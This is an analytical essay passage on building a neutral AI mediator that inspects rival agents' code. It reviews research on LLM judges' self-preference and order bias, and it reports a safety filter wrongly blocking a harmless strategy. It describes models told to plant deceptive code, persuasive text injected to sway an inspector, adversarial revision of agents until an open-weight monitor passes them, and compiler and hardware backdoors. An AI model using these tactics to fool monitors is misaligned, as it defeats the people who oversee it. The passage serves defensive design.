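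In their one experiment, they generated a thousand small random graphs (sets of points with lines between some of them) and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now long outdated, whether a colouring gave connected points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time. It accepted 14% of the correct colourings, and 83% of the colourings it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 8% of the wrong ones.

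A mediator with these error rates would barely deter cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 is below 2 × 0.14 = 0.28. But it would wrongly fail 86% of compliant pairs, so almost nobody would gain from using it.

The test was harder than necessary because the prompt allowed only a yes or no answer and ruled out writing code, although a few lines of code can check a colouring perfectly. The researchers noticed that models succeeded more often when they wrote such a program instead. A mediator should use ordinary software for everything it can check, and rely on a model's judgement only for the rest.

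### From a sketch to a prototype

A proposal on an online forum applies the idea to rival AI laboratories that would all prefer to slow down but don't dare to go first. Each laboratory sends its true position to a language model in an enclave, for example that it would accept a six-month pause if its competitors did the same. The model outputs only "deal" or "no deal", and after a "no deal" the enclave deletes everything.

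The proposal leaves several problems open. Nothing makes the laboratories keep a deal, the model may favour some outcomes, and a laboratory with a strong bargaining position may not want to take part. Laboratories could also submit false positions to learn about their rivals. If a rival's longest acceptable pause is between 1 and 16 months, a laboratory could find it with four answers by halving the range each time. Under the proposal, the model could also announce the minimum terms of a deal or how close the parties came, which would reveal more than a bare verdict.

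Duddu and He built and tested a system. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an H100 and gave them tasks such as answering questions about a private document without revealing the names, places or dates in it. The answers were free text, so a model could be tricked into including a secret. Without protection, hostile queries succeeded in 49% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

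The researchers then trained the models to resist such queries and added another model that checked every answer and rewrote any that leaked. After this, at most 4% of attacks succeeded, even though they were designed with knowledge of the defence. Producing an answer took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it took another 29.4. The true leak rate may be higher, because the researchers counted only secrets that an automatic tool had recognised in the documents.

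A mediator that can output only three verdicts doesn't need this editing, because it releases no free text. But its response time could still leak information. A language model takes longer to write a longer answer, so Duddu and He padded every answer to the same length. A mediator that reasons before reaching a verdict should pad its reasoning in the same way.

### How well models read other agents' programs

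The third property, capability, is the hardest to establish. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested it with 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models read each program's source code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers repeated the test on disguised versions of the code to see whether the models relied on revealing names such as "TitForTat".

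| Model | Original names | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models followed the logic of the code and not just its labels. They made more mistakes on programs that use random numbers. These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

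A mediator would not need a model for this question. The researchers got the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, and a mediator could do the same. Reading the code becomes useful for questions that a few runs can't settle, such as how a program would treat opponents it has not met. The programs also came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

In a second experiment, language models wrote the programs, and each could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some of the models to deceive. Only these models regularly planted misleading code, according to a GPT-4o judge, but they exploited cooperative opponents only moderately. Every player used the same model, Kimi K2, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could deceive a less capable inspector.

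In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read a partner's code and write a program that would work well with it. It solved three simple coordination games almost immediately. In a more complex game, where two agents had to collect food together, its results varied widely and got worse towards the end. The partners shared a goal, so neither had a reason to hide anything.

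Lin and colleagues also explain why this approach needs source code. A neural network's weights are millions or billions of numbers, and very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour, so one network can't usefully read another's weights as input. A model acting as mediator can read an agent's prompt, its tools and the conventional program around it, but it has to run tests to judge the weights, and in AuditBench such tests often missed the hidden behaviour.

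The experiment in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) comes closest to a mediator's job. Glass wrote nine short strategies in plain English for a game in which one player decides whether to share a sum or take it all. A language model read both players' strategies and answered with one of two words. Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different company, agreed with Opus in 79, and Claude Fable 5 agreed in 78.

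This shows that the models were consistent, but not that they were right, because the only answers to compare them with were each other's. The five disputed pairings all turned on vague terms, such as whether a strategy counts as "reciprocal". Two details from the experiment would also matter to a mediator:

- One strategy shares with anyone who would share with it. When two such strategies meet, sharing and taking are both consistent answers. Claude chose sharing, which Glass defends as what the strategy's author probably intended. It is the same circularity that arises when a verdict depends on what both agents will do after hearing it. The prompt should require "could not decide" in such cases, or the model may settle them by guessing the owner's intention.
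- A safety filter mistook one harmless strategy for a cybersecurity risk and blocked Claude Fable 5 from answering in eight pairings. An older Claude model answered instead. If this happened during an inspection, a model that the owners had never agreed on would deliver the verdict.

The most reliable way to use a model is to make it prove its answer. An AI agent built on Claude models did this for Duclaux and colleagues, proving in Lean how some of their eight programs act towards each other.

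A model that reports a flaw can similarly supply an input that triggers it, and the mediator can check the report by running the program on that input. But a failure to find a flaw doesn't prove that the program has none. None of these experiments measured how often a model overlooks a flaw that an owner has deliberately hidden in source code, and a mediator's false-pass rate depends mostly on that.

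### Favouring related models

A model may also favor one owner's agent over the other's. The evidence comes from experiments in which language models grade other models' work. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models answer the same questions and then judge each other's answers in pairs. Models judged answers from other models in their family but never their own.

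The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than other families' answers, largely because Qwen's answers were better. To account for this difference in quality, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. On average, a family received 6.7 points more support from its own judge than from the other three, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

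Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word by word, as text from other families. When the researchers controlled for this, the measured effect shrank by 61%.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found similar favouritism in models that judge text about images. Every model tested preferred its own output, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. Models based on Qwen also rated one another too favourably in nine of 12 cases.

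Newer models did not show this preference overall in an experiment that removed writing style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to choose 20 elements for a story from a list of 200. The same models then scored the selections without knowing which model had made each one. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

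The favouritism returned when the prompt said who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". All ten judges showed the effect on average, and it made no difference whether the label was true.

These results suggest that models respond more to a familiar style and stated authorship than to any hidden recognition of their own work. Code can have a familiar style and can also state who wrote it. If a language model wrote one agent's code, a mediator from the same model family may find that code easier to follow and judge it more leniently.

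Judging whether code meets a condition differs from choosing the better of two answers, so the effect on verdicts could be larger or smaller. Suppose the 6.7 points carried over to false passes, and the mediator wrongly passed 15% of one owner's defectors but 21.7% of the favoured owner's. If half of all opponents defect, an owner who would lose 10 by cooperating with a defector can accept a false-pass rate of up to 18%. The favoured owner could then rely on the mediator, because the other owner's defectors pass only 15% of the time, but the other owner would face the 21.7% rate and could not.

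### Order and persuasive text

The order in which an AI judge reads two answers can matter more than who wrote them. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the judges chose the first answer 78% of the time. When the researchers swapped the order, 55.4% of the decisions reversed. A judge guessing at random would reverse only half of its decisions, so these judges were systematically following position. Gemma did worst, reversing 78.8%. These models date from 2024, and the pairs of answers were often close in quality. Judging a clear-cut condition should produce fewer reversals.

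An owner can also try to influence the inspector by putting claims or instructions for it in comments, unused text or the agent's own prompt. The label experiment shows that a false claim of authorship can work as well as a true one. Duddu and He's hostile queries show that a party's text can make an unprotected model ignore its instructions almost every time. Neither experiment tested whether such text can turn a "no" into a "yes", but owners with much at stake should assume that it can.

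One defence is to remove comments and scramble every name before the model reads the code. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, this lowered o4-mini's accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. The defence would also remove false labels and many signs of who wrote the code. It doesn't work on an agent's prompt, because the prompt's exact wording determines how the agent behaves. The mediator has to read the prompt unchanged, including any sentence meant to persuade the mediator.

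### Limiting the damage

Restricting the output to three verdicts limits what the mediator can reveal, but it doesn't make the verdict correct. Persuasive text can still change the answer, and if the model reads both programs together, one owner could include text telling it to base the verdict on a secret in the other's code. The restriction should apply only to what leaves the enclave. A model can be twice as accurate if it reasons first, as the results for Mistral Small show, so the mediator should let it reason at length and then delete everything but the verdict.

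The simplest way to avoid order effects is to show the model one program at a time, which works whenever the condition applies to each program separately. This also prevents either owner from using text in their own program to ask the model about the other's code. If the model has to compare the programs, the mediator can run it with the programs in both orders and accept only a verdict that stays the same. If the model were as unstable as Awuni and colleagues' judges, more than half of the comparisons would then end in "could not decide".

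The owners can also use several models from different makers. Suppose each model has a 12% false-pass rate and a 12% false-fail rate, roughly the error rate of o4-mini in the code-reading test, and the models' mistakes are independent. The last column below shows the highest false-pass rate an honest owner can accept if half of opponents defect and an exploited owner loses 100.

| Rule for a pass | False passes | False fails | Highest acceptable false-pass rate |
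|---|---|---|---|
| One model passes the pair | 12% | 12% | 1.8% |
| Two of three models pass it | 4% | 4% | 1.9% |
| All three models pass it | 0.2% | 32% | 1.4% |

The verdict is safe enough only if all three models must agree, and under that rule honest owners lose almost a third of their bargains. Models trained on similar data probably share some mistakes. If a quarter of each model's false passes came from code that fools all three, the combined false-pass rate would be about 3%, which is again too high.

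Glass's results give some idea of how often a panel would disagree. His three models split on five of 81 pairings, so requiring a unanimous verdict would have left about 6% undecided. But two of the three were Claude models, and models can agree on a wrong verdict.

Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges on a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented every model family equally. If all the models have to agree, one that favours agents built on its own family cannot pass a bad agent by itself, but one that is harsh on agents built on other families can fail a good one. The owners could leave out any family that either agent is built on, although that may leave few makers to choose from.

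### A model that everyone can study

If the model's weights are public, both owners can test it as much as they like and confirm that the enclave runs the same copy. Shumailov and colleagues point out that public weights also let an attacker search for inputs that fool the model. An owner can run the model privately and keep revising a defecting agent until it passes. If each revision has an independent 1% chance of a false pass, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. Limiting the number of official inspections doesn't help, because the owner submits only the version that already passes.

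A secret model prevents this practice, but the owners must then accept an inspector they can't examine. Its maker might have given it a preference or a hidden backdoor, and might also sell the model that one of the agents runs on. Shumailov and colleagues consider full attestation of such a model impractical or even impossible, so open models are the realistic choice for now.

The owners could instead agree on a pool of public models and let the enclave draw some of them at random after both agents are submitted. Suppose a cheat has prepared code that fools five models out of ten. If the enclave draws three and all of them must pass the code, the cheat gets through one time in 12. Requiring all ten to pass the code would stop this cheat, but with the error rates above it would also reject 72% of honest pairs. A cheat with enough computing power might still find code that fools the whole pool.

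The owners can reduce what such a cheat gains by having a small, verified outer program control the agent's final move and spending limit. The model would then judge only how the agent negotiates. If the model wrongly passed an agent, an owner might get a worse bargain but would not lose the whole account.

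## How both parties can check the mediator itself

Two owners who cannot trust each other's code have no obvious reason to trust the mediator's. The mediator is also a program, and somebody wrote it, compiled it and chose the machine it runs on. If the owners asked a second inspector to examine the mediator, they would need a third to examine the second, and so on.

Publishing the mediator's source code leaves both owners with less to take on trust. With reproducible builds and attestation, they can confirm that an enclave is running the same file they built from that source. But they still have to trust the compiler, which can be corrupt in a way that no source code reveals, including its own.

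### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He used the compiler for the language C. Its own source is in C, so programmers make each new version by compiling the source with the old version. Thompson corrupted it in four steps:

1. He added lines to the compiler's source that recognise the Unix login program and compile it wrongly, so that it accepts a password Thompson knows as well as the user's own.
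2. He added more lines that recognise the compiler's own source and insert both sets of lines whenever someone compiles it.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted all the added lines from the source.

From then on, the source of both programs was clean, but the installed compiler put the lines back whenever someone recompiled either one. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect against this. He added that the same trick works in other programs that handle programs, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

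A corrupt compiler could recognise the mediator's source and add a rule to the mediator that passes any agent containing a certain string. Both owners would read the same harmless source, build it with the same compiler and get the same hash, so reproducible builds alone would not expose the rule.

### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), developed a test for this attack from an idea that he credits to Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, compiler A is supposed to be the result of compiling its published source with an earlier copy of itself. The test needs a second compiler, T, that can handle the same source:

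1. Compile A's source with T. The resulting compiler, B, is a different file from A because T translates programs in its own way, but it should do whatever A's source describes.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B.
3. Compare the new file with A.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B follow the same instructions, so they produce bit-for-bit identical files from the same source. If A contains Thompson's trick, its file includes instructions that the source does not. The file from step 2 lacks them, unless T contains the same trick.

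The test requires A to always produce the same output from the same source. T may be slow, buggy or malicious, as long as it contains nothing that reacts to A's source. Wheeler formally proved that the test works and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a Lisp compiler that had been corrupted on purpose.

This suits two rivals because each can choose or write its own T after the other has committed to a version of A, so neither has to trust the other's choice. An owner trying to corrupt the mediator's compiler would also have to corrupt a compiler that the rival had yet to pick.

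A match shows only that the file corresponds to its source, so the owners still have to read the source. Wheeler cites a 2016 discovery that Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. His test would not normally detect such behaviour.

Hardware is harder to check, because nobody has a simple way to test whether two chips are identical. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2, which a single employee at a chip factory could plant. Wheeler hopes that X-ray methods that map a chip without damaging it will eventually let people compare the chip with its design.

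### Where the regress can end

The owners can stop adding inspectors when they reach one simple enough to read in full. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a working example. Guix, a system for building and distributing free software, starts from hex0, a 357-byte program that turns pairs of typed digits into bytes. Hex0's own source consists of such pairs with comments, so a patient reader can check every byte. Hex0 is used to build more capable tools, which eventually include full compilers. LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) relayed the project's announcement that more than 22,000 software packages now trace back to hex0. The bootstrap is not quite complete, because a ready-made program still runs the build and the hardware must still be trusted.

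If checking an agent is easier than building it, a mediator can be small enough for each owner's own experts to read line by line. A program that checks formal proofs about an agent's behaviour can be far smaller than the agent, and so can a program that tests whether the agent's outer layer defects after a "no" verdict.

The principle fails when only a very capable mediator can understand the agents. A language model that judges whether an agent negotiates in good faith may have as many weights as the agent, and nobody can read them in full. A reader of *Daimons* raised this difficulty in 2012, and Reay proposed in response a series of Monitors, each a little more capable than the last. But mistakes accumulate. If each Monitor has a 99% chance of correctly approving the next and the errors are independent, all ten approvals in a chain are correct only about 90% of the time. A corrupt Monitor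 could also approve a corrupt successor, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its hidden lines.

If the owners can't inspect such a mediator, they can still test it with decoys. Each owner prepares some agents that cheat and some that comply, and submits them in encrypted form so that nobody else knows which submissions are tests. If half of opponents defect and an exploited owner loses 100, the false-pass rate must be below 0.018. To be 95% confident that it is, an owner would need to see the mediator reject about 165 cheating decoys in a row. The test covers only the kinds of cheating that the owner thought to include, so a mediator with a hidden trigger would pass it and still let through the one agent that its designer chose.

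### Measuring a secret object

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem for more than thirty years. Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can count by looking at missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. Radiation measurements can confirm this, but they also reveal the warhead's design.

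The usual proposal is an information barrier, a system that measures the object, analyses the data internally and displays only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two approaches. An attribute system checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain amount of plutonium. A template system compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine.

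Before the device is used, the host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that it won't leak secrets. Establishing this is called certification. The inspector must be sure that the result is genuine, and establishing that is called authentication. With two agents, each owner is both host and inspector, so each certifies the mediator to protect their own code and authenticates it to rely on its verdict about the rival's code.

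Authentication is difficult because the device usually stays in the host's building. Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". The inspector can't examine the machine after it has measured a warhead either, because it might still contain the measurements. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that a barrier that hides secrets well also hides the evidence that it works.

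Certification has to cover what the verdict reveals as well as the machine. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, simulated a container that should hold caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wants to prove that the contents are legitimate without revealing the second isotope. An information barrier reports "valid" if the radiation count falls within a set range. For some ranges, the verdict could reveal nearly 0.8 of the 1 bit needed to identify the second isotope.

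That figure is for the inspector whose existing beliefs make the verdict most revealing. For example, an inspector might already know that the container holds either a legitimate item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium. A reliable verdict then reveals the isotope. An owner certifying a mediator should therefore ask what a rival could infer from the verdict and what it already knows.

Many prototypes have been too complicated for either side to check thoroughly. One American system from the era of joint work with Russia used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that no system had satisfied both sides' requirements at once. The United States once certified a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors could not authenticate it.

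### The last private look

Both sides want to be the last to examine the device in private, because whoever goes last could tamper with it undetected. The inspector could add a hidden transmitter, and the host could add a hidden switch that produces a pass.

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for both to get most of what they want:

1. The two sides design the system together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
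2. The host certifies several copies in private.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. The rest become spares under a joint seal.
4. The inspector examines the take-home copies in its own laboratory, where it can run any test it likes or take them apart.
5. Both sides test the copy they are going to use, on the host's premises.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

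The host is the last party to privately examine the copy that measures the warhead, so it can be confident that the inspector hasn't altered it. The inspector never privately examines that copy, but it does privately examine others, and the host could not know in advance which copies those would be.

MacArthur and colleagues do not calculate how likely this is to catch a dishonest host, but the calculation is simple if the laboratory always recognises an altered copy. Suppose the host prepares ten copies and alters some of them to give false passes. Even if the inspector finds nothing wrong, the copy picked for the inspection may happen to be an honest one.

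| Copies altered | Cheat succeeds, 1 copy taken home | Host caught, 1 copy taken home | Cheat succeeds, 3 copies taken home | Host caught, 3 copies taken home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 28% | 50% | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In general, if the inspector selects m + 1 copies, uses one at random for the inspection, and takes the other m back to the laboratory, the host succeeds only if the copy used in the inspection is the only altered one. A single altered copy is m times as likely to go to the laboratory as to be used in the inspection, so the host is caught at least m times as often as it succeeds, however many copies it makes or alters.

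Let G be what the host gains from a successful cheat, compared with honest behaviour, and B what it loses if caught. Cheating does not pay if

G ≤ mB.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a false pass lets a defector earn 3 instead of 2, so the gain from cheating, G, is 1. An owner caught with an altered mediator loses a bargain worth 2, so taking apart one copy is enough to deter cheating. If a false pass were worth 100 more than the honest bargain, the inspector would have to take apart 50 copies, or the parties would have to agree on a larger penalty.

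All this depends on the laboratory recognising an altered copy. If it did so only half the time, the host's best chance of success with ten copies and three taken home would rise from 13% to 23%. If it never did, the host could alter every copy and always succeed. MacArthur and colleagues therefore want a simple, modular design with complete documentation and no "black boxes", meaning parts that one side doesn't fully understand. They also want the device to retain nothing secret once it is switched off.

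Random selection is useful mainly for checking the mediator's hardware, because the owners can compare two copies of a program by their hashes but can't hash a processor. One owner could supply ten identical servers, and the other could choose which to use and which to dismantle. Since both owners have code to protect, neither could take the chosen server afterwards, so they would have to destroy it or guard it jointly.

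Functional testing is easier for a mediator that inspects code than for a detector that inspects warheads. Inspectors can't readily slip an unknown test object into a warhead detector, because the host controls the building and the nuclear material and would know which object it was. With code, encryption avoids this problem by hiding which agent is the decoy.

MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that the practical side of random selection is not well understood. Someone has to guard the copies from certification until use, which can become cumbersome and expensive. They also assume that both sides are committed to making the agreement work, which may not be true of two rival owners.

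### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to reduce how much each side has to check. Their prototype, IBX II, uses an Apple IIe home computer, whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Current processors have billions.

Proponents of using the 6502, a simple chip from the 1970s, in warhead inspections give two reasons to trust it. The chip is so limited that it leaves very little room for a hidden switch or a software backdoor. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s sabotaged it to defeat inspection equipment that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have since photographed the 6502, drawn its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors, so both sides can compare the chip with a public circuit diagram.

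The argument is weaker for the rest of the machine. Kütt and Glaser had to build two new circuit cards, one to power the radiation detector and one to digitise its signals. The plans are public, but the power card contains a commercial power module, which they say would be straightforward to replace with simpler parts.

A template system also has to store its template, which is itself a secret. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed putting it on a punched card. An inspection works like this:

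1. The host privately measures a warhead and sorts the gamma rays it detects into 12 energy bins, each 250 keV wide. (The keV, or kiloelectronvolt, is a unit of energy.) The 12 counts are the template.
2. The host punches the counts into a card, along with 208 bits of its own choosing that make the card impossible to guess.
3. The machine reads the card and displays its hash. The inspector writes this down and can check at every later inspection that the host is using the same card.
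4. The machine measures a reference warhead that the inspector trusts, perhaps one picked directly from a missile. If the reference passes, both sides accept the card.
5. The machine measures each new object until it has recorded 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and displays "pass" or "fail".

To compare an object with the template, the machine calculates

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

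where Nᵢ is the measured count in bin i, Tᵢ is the count on the card, and the sum runs over all 12 bins. The result is small if the two sets of counts differ only by chance. Glaser and colleagues used 30 as an example of a pass threshold, which a genuine object would exceed about once in a thousand measurements. In 100 repeated measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, every result was well below 30.

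After a hundred passes in a row, the false-fail rate is probably below 3%. These tests don't measure the false-pass rate, because they all used the same genuine object. Real warheads of one type also differ slightly in age and manufacture, so the parties might have to agree on a higher threshold, which would make it easier for a fake to pass.

Another advantage of the card over an electronic memory is that the host can cover it with a mask whose holes show the inspector only selected data. For example, a mask could reveal the count in the bin dominated by a known calibration source. The inspector could then check that the count is plausible while learning very little about the warhead.

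Despite this work, Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no information barrier had yet been successfully authenticated, mainly because it was hard to get inspectors to trust the hardware, the software and the template.

### Tests that never record the secret

Keeping secrets out of the equipment also makes it easier to trust. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and confirms that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the two still match.

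If one bag had five fewer marbles, Alice could prepare one pair of buckets with a difference of five to make up for it. The trick works only if Bob leaves that pair until last, a one in ten chance. Three rounds would reduce her chance to one in a thousand. Bob learns almost nothing about the bags, because he sees only totals that include a large random number.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a physical version. Neutrons passing through an object form an image by leaving bubbles in detectors behind it. Before the inspection, the host privately loads the detectors with the negative of the expected image. If the object is genuine, the negative and the new image add up to the same total everywhere, apart from random noise, so the inspector sees a flat pattern that contains no information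 about the object.

Philippe and colleagues used an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood in place of a warhead. The genuine arrangement produced the expected flat pattern. Three of the four fakes they tested stood out clearly. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, differed from the genuine arrangement by an amount that chance would produce only 1.3% of the time. They recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such small differences.

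The inspector randomly assigns a set of detectors to each object so that the host can't reliably pair a fake with a negative prepared to match it. Suppose there are ten objects, including the reference, and a mismatch has a 10% chance of going unnoticed. If the host prepares one negative to match one fake, the two have a one in ten chance of being paired. If they aren't paired, the mismatch still has a 10% chance of going unnoticed, so the host escapes detection with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Retesting lowers this probability.

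In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, identified two weaknesses in the original proposal. First, the test shows only that the objects are alike, so without a trusted reference warhead, they could all be equivalent to an empty container. Second, the protection disappears when a test goes wrong. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detectors would show the host's negative, and with it the secret. Even slight misalignments could reveal something over many measurements. The researchers liked letting the inspector choose at the last minute and thought this could be valuable with other kinds of equipment too.

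### Progress since 2020

Padilla, Siefert and colleagues (2023), in *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, still called authentication the crux of the problem. Their system applies machine learning to data from ordinary detectors and identifies weapons-grade material with over 90% accuracy. It is more flexible than the Princeton machine, but its learned program is much harder to read than that machine's sum over 12 bins.

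In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) divide the device between the two sides. The host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, so it knows the hardware has no hidden transmitter. The inspector supplies the firmware, so it knows how the device calculates the result. Each side also provides its own display unit. The inspector still has to trust the host's hardware to run the firmware correctly, but to cheat, the host would have to design hardware that subverts a program it didn't write.

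The largest change is a design that lets inspectors open the machine. Marleau (2025) points out in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that earlier zero-knowledge devices still contained a secret, the negative that the host had loaded. The Sandia systems, CONFIDANTE for neutrons and COGNIZANT for gamma rays, never hold a secret. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single detector inside a rotating mask. Wherever one half of the mask blocks radiation, the opposite half lets it through. If the objects are identical, the detector loses as much radiation from one as it gains from the other, so the total stays constant as the mask turns. If they differ, the total rises and falls.

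Inspectors can examine the detector, electronics and mask beforehand, and test the system with a trusted neutron source at a distance they choose. During the measurement, they see only whether a simple counter has gone above an agreed maximum or below an agreed minimum. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues reported twenty laboratory trials of the procedure in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025). When the objects differed, the alarm went off about as often as their models had predicted.

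In August 2025, the team took both systems to Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. They measured two warhead-like assemblies that contained no explosives or electrical parts. According to Marleau, both systems could show a match and a mismatch. The system's developers ran this trial themselves, and it did not test whether a foreign inspector would trust the results. The design still needs a trusted reference warhead, and tiny fluctuations in the count could reveal details of the warhead's design if inspectors kept the data from many measurements.

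These devices check whether two objects are the same, which is the easiest thing to check about code because two files can be compared by their hashes. The methods for building trust in the equipment are more useful for a code mediator, since joint design, random selection and machines that hold no secrets afterwards help whatever the agreed condition is.

### Equipment for verifying AI agreements

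States may want to agree on limits for AI, for example that nobody trains a model above a certain size or deploys one without testing it. To verify compliance, they would have to learn something about what happens inside each other's data centres without seeing the models. Each state would be the host in its own data centres and an inspector in the other's.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six to avoid detection. If each had an even chance of exposing a violation and their failures were independent, at least one would expose it 98% of the time. The researchers caution that much of this technology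 does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attack.

The separate monitoring devices matter most for mutual trust. A state has little reason to believe an attestation from a chip that its rival designed, because a chip's security features are only as trustworthy as its maker. A monitoring device can be much simpler than an AI chip, and the two states can design it together.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device of this sort. A small "guarantee processor" would sit next to each AI chip, monitor how the chip is used and enforce agreed rules. This follows the principle that an inspector should be simpler than what it inspects. The processor's design would be open source, so any state could audit it, and an enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip against tampering. States would still have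 to verify that the factory had built the processor to the public design, and that the enclosure could withstand a government with months of private access.

Random selection could help with the factory problem, because data centres would need thousands of these devices. If a state altered 1% of them, inspectors who dismantled 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. They would be less likely to catch a state that altered only the few devices attached to a secret project, unless they could choose from devices already installed.

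The records that such devices produce need protection too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes giving each warhead a digital "passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments that covers its whole life. The protocol combines American and Russian hash functions. If each record carries both hashes side by side, anyone altering it later would have to defeat both functions, so each state only has to trust its own to detect changes. However, a weakness in either function could expose the record's contents. States could use the same method to record which AI models they have tested.

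Parts of this were technically feasible by 2026, but the evaluator in Google DeepMind's pilot trusted Google's cloud and signatures, as well as code that had not been fully inspected. A rival state would have to replace each of these with equipment it had helped design, selected at random and taken apart.

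## Neutrality: bias, payment and the choice of conditions

A mediator that keeps every secret and makes few mistakes can still give one owner an advantage, depending on which mistakes it makes, who pays it and whose agent already fits the agreed condition.

### Two tests of neutrality

The first test for bias is to swap the parties. A tester submits two programs, one under each owner's name, records the verdicts, then swaps the names and repeats the inspection. Each program's verdict, and any joint verdict, should stay the same. A mediator that never learns who submitted which program, and reads each one separately, passes this test automatically.

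A mediator that treats any given program the same whoever submits it could still be unfair. Suppose it understands one owner's programming language well and the other's badly. The second owner then suffers most of its mistakes. The second test therefore compares error rates. The two owners' defectors should be equally likely to pass, and their compliant programs should be equally likely to fail.

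Overall accuracy can hide a large difference. Suppose half of each owner's agents are defectors, and the mediator announces "yes" only if both programs pass.

| | First owner's programs | Second owner's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors that pass | 10% | 0% |
| Compliant programs that fail | 0% | 10% |
| Correct results | 95% | 95% |

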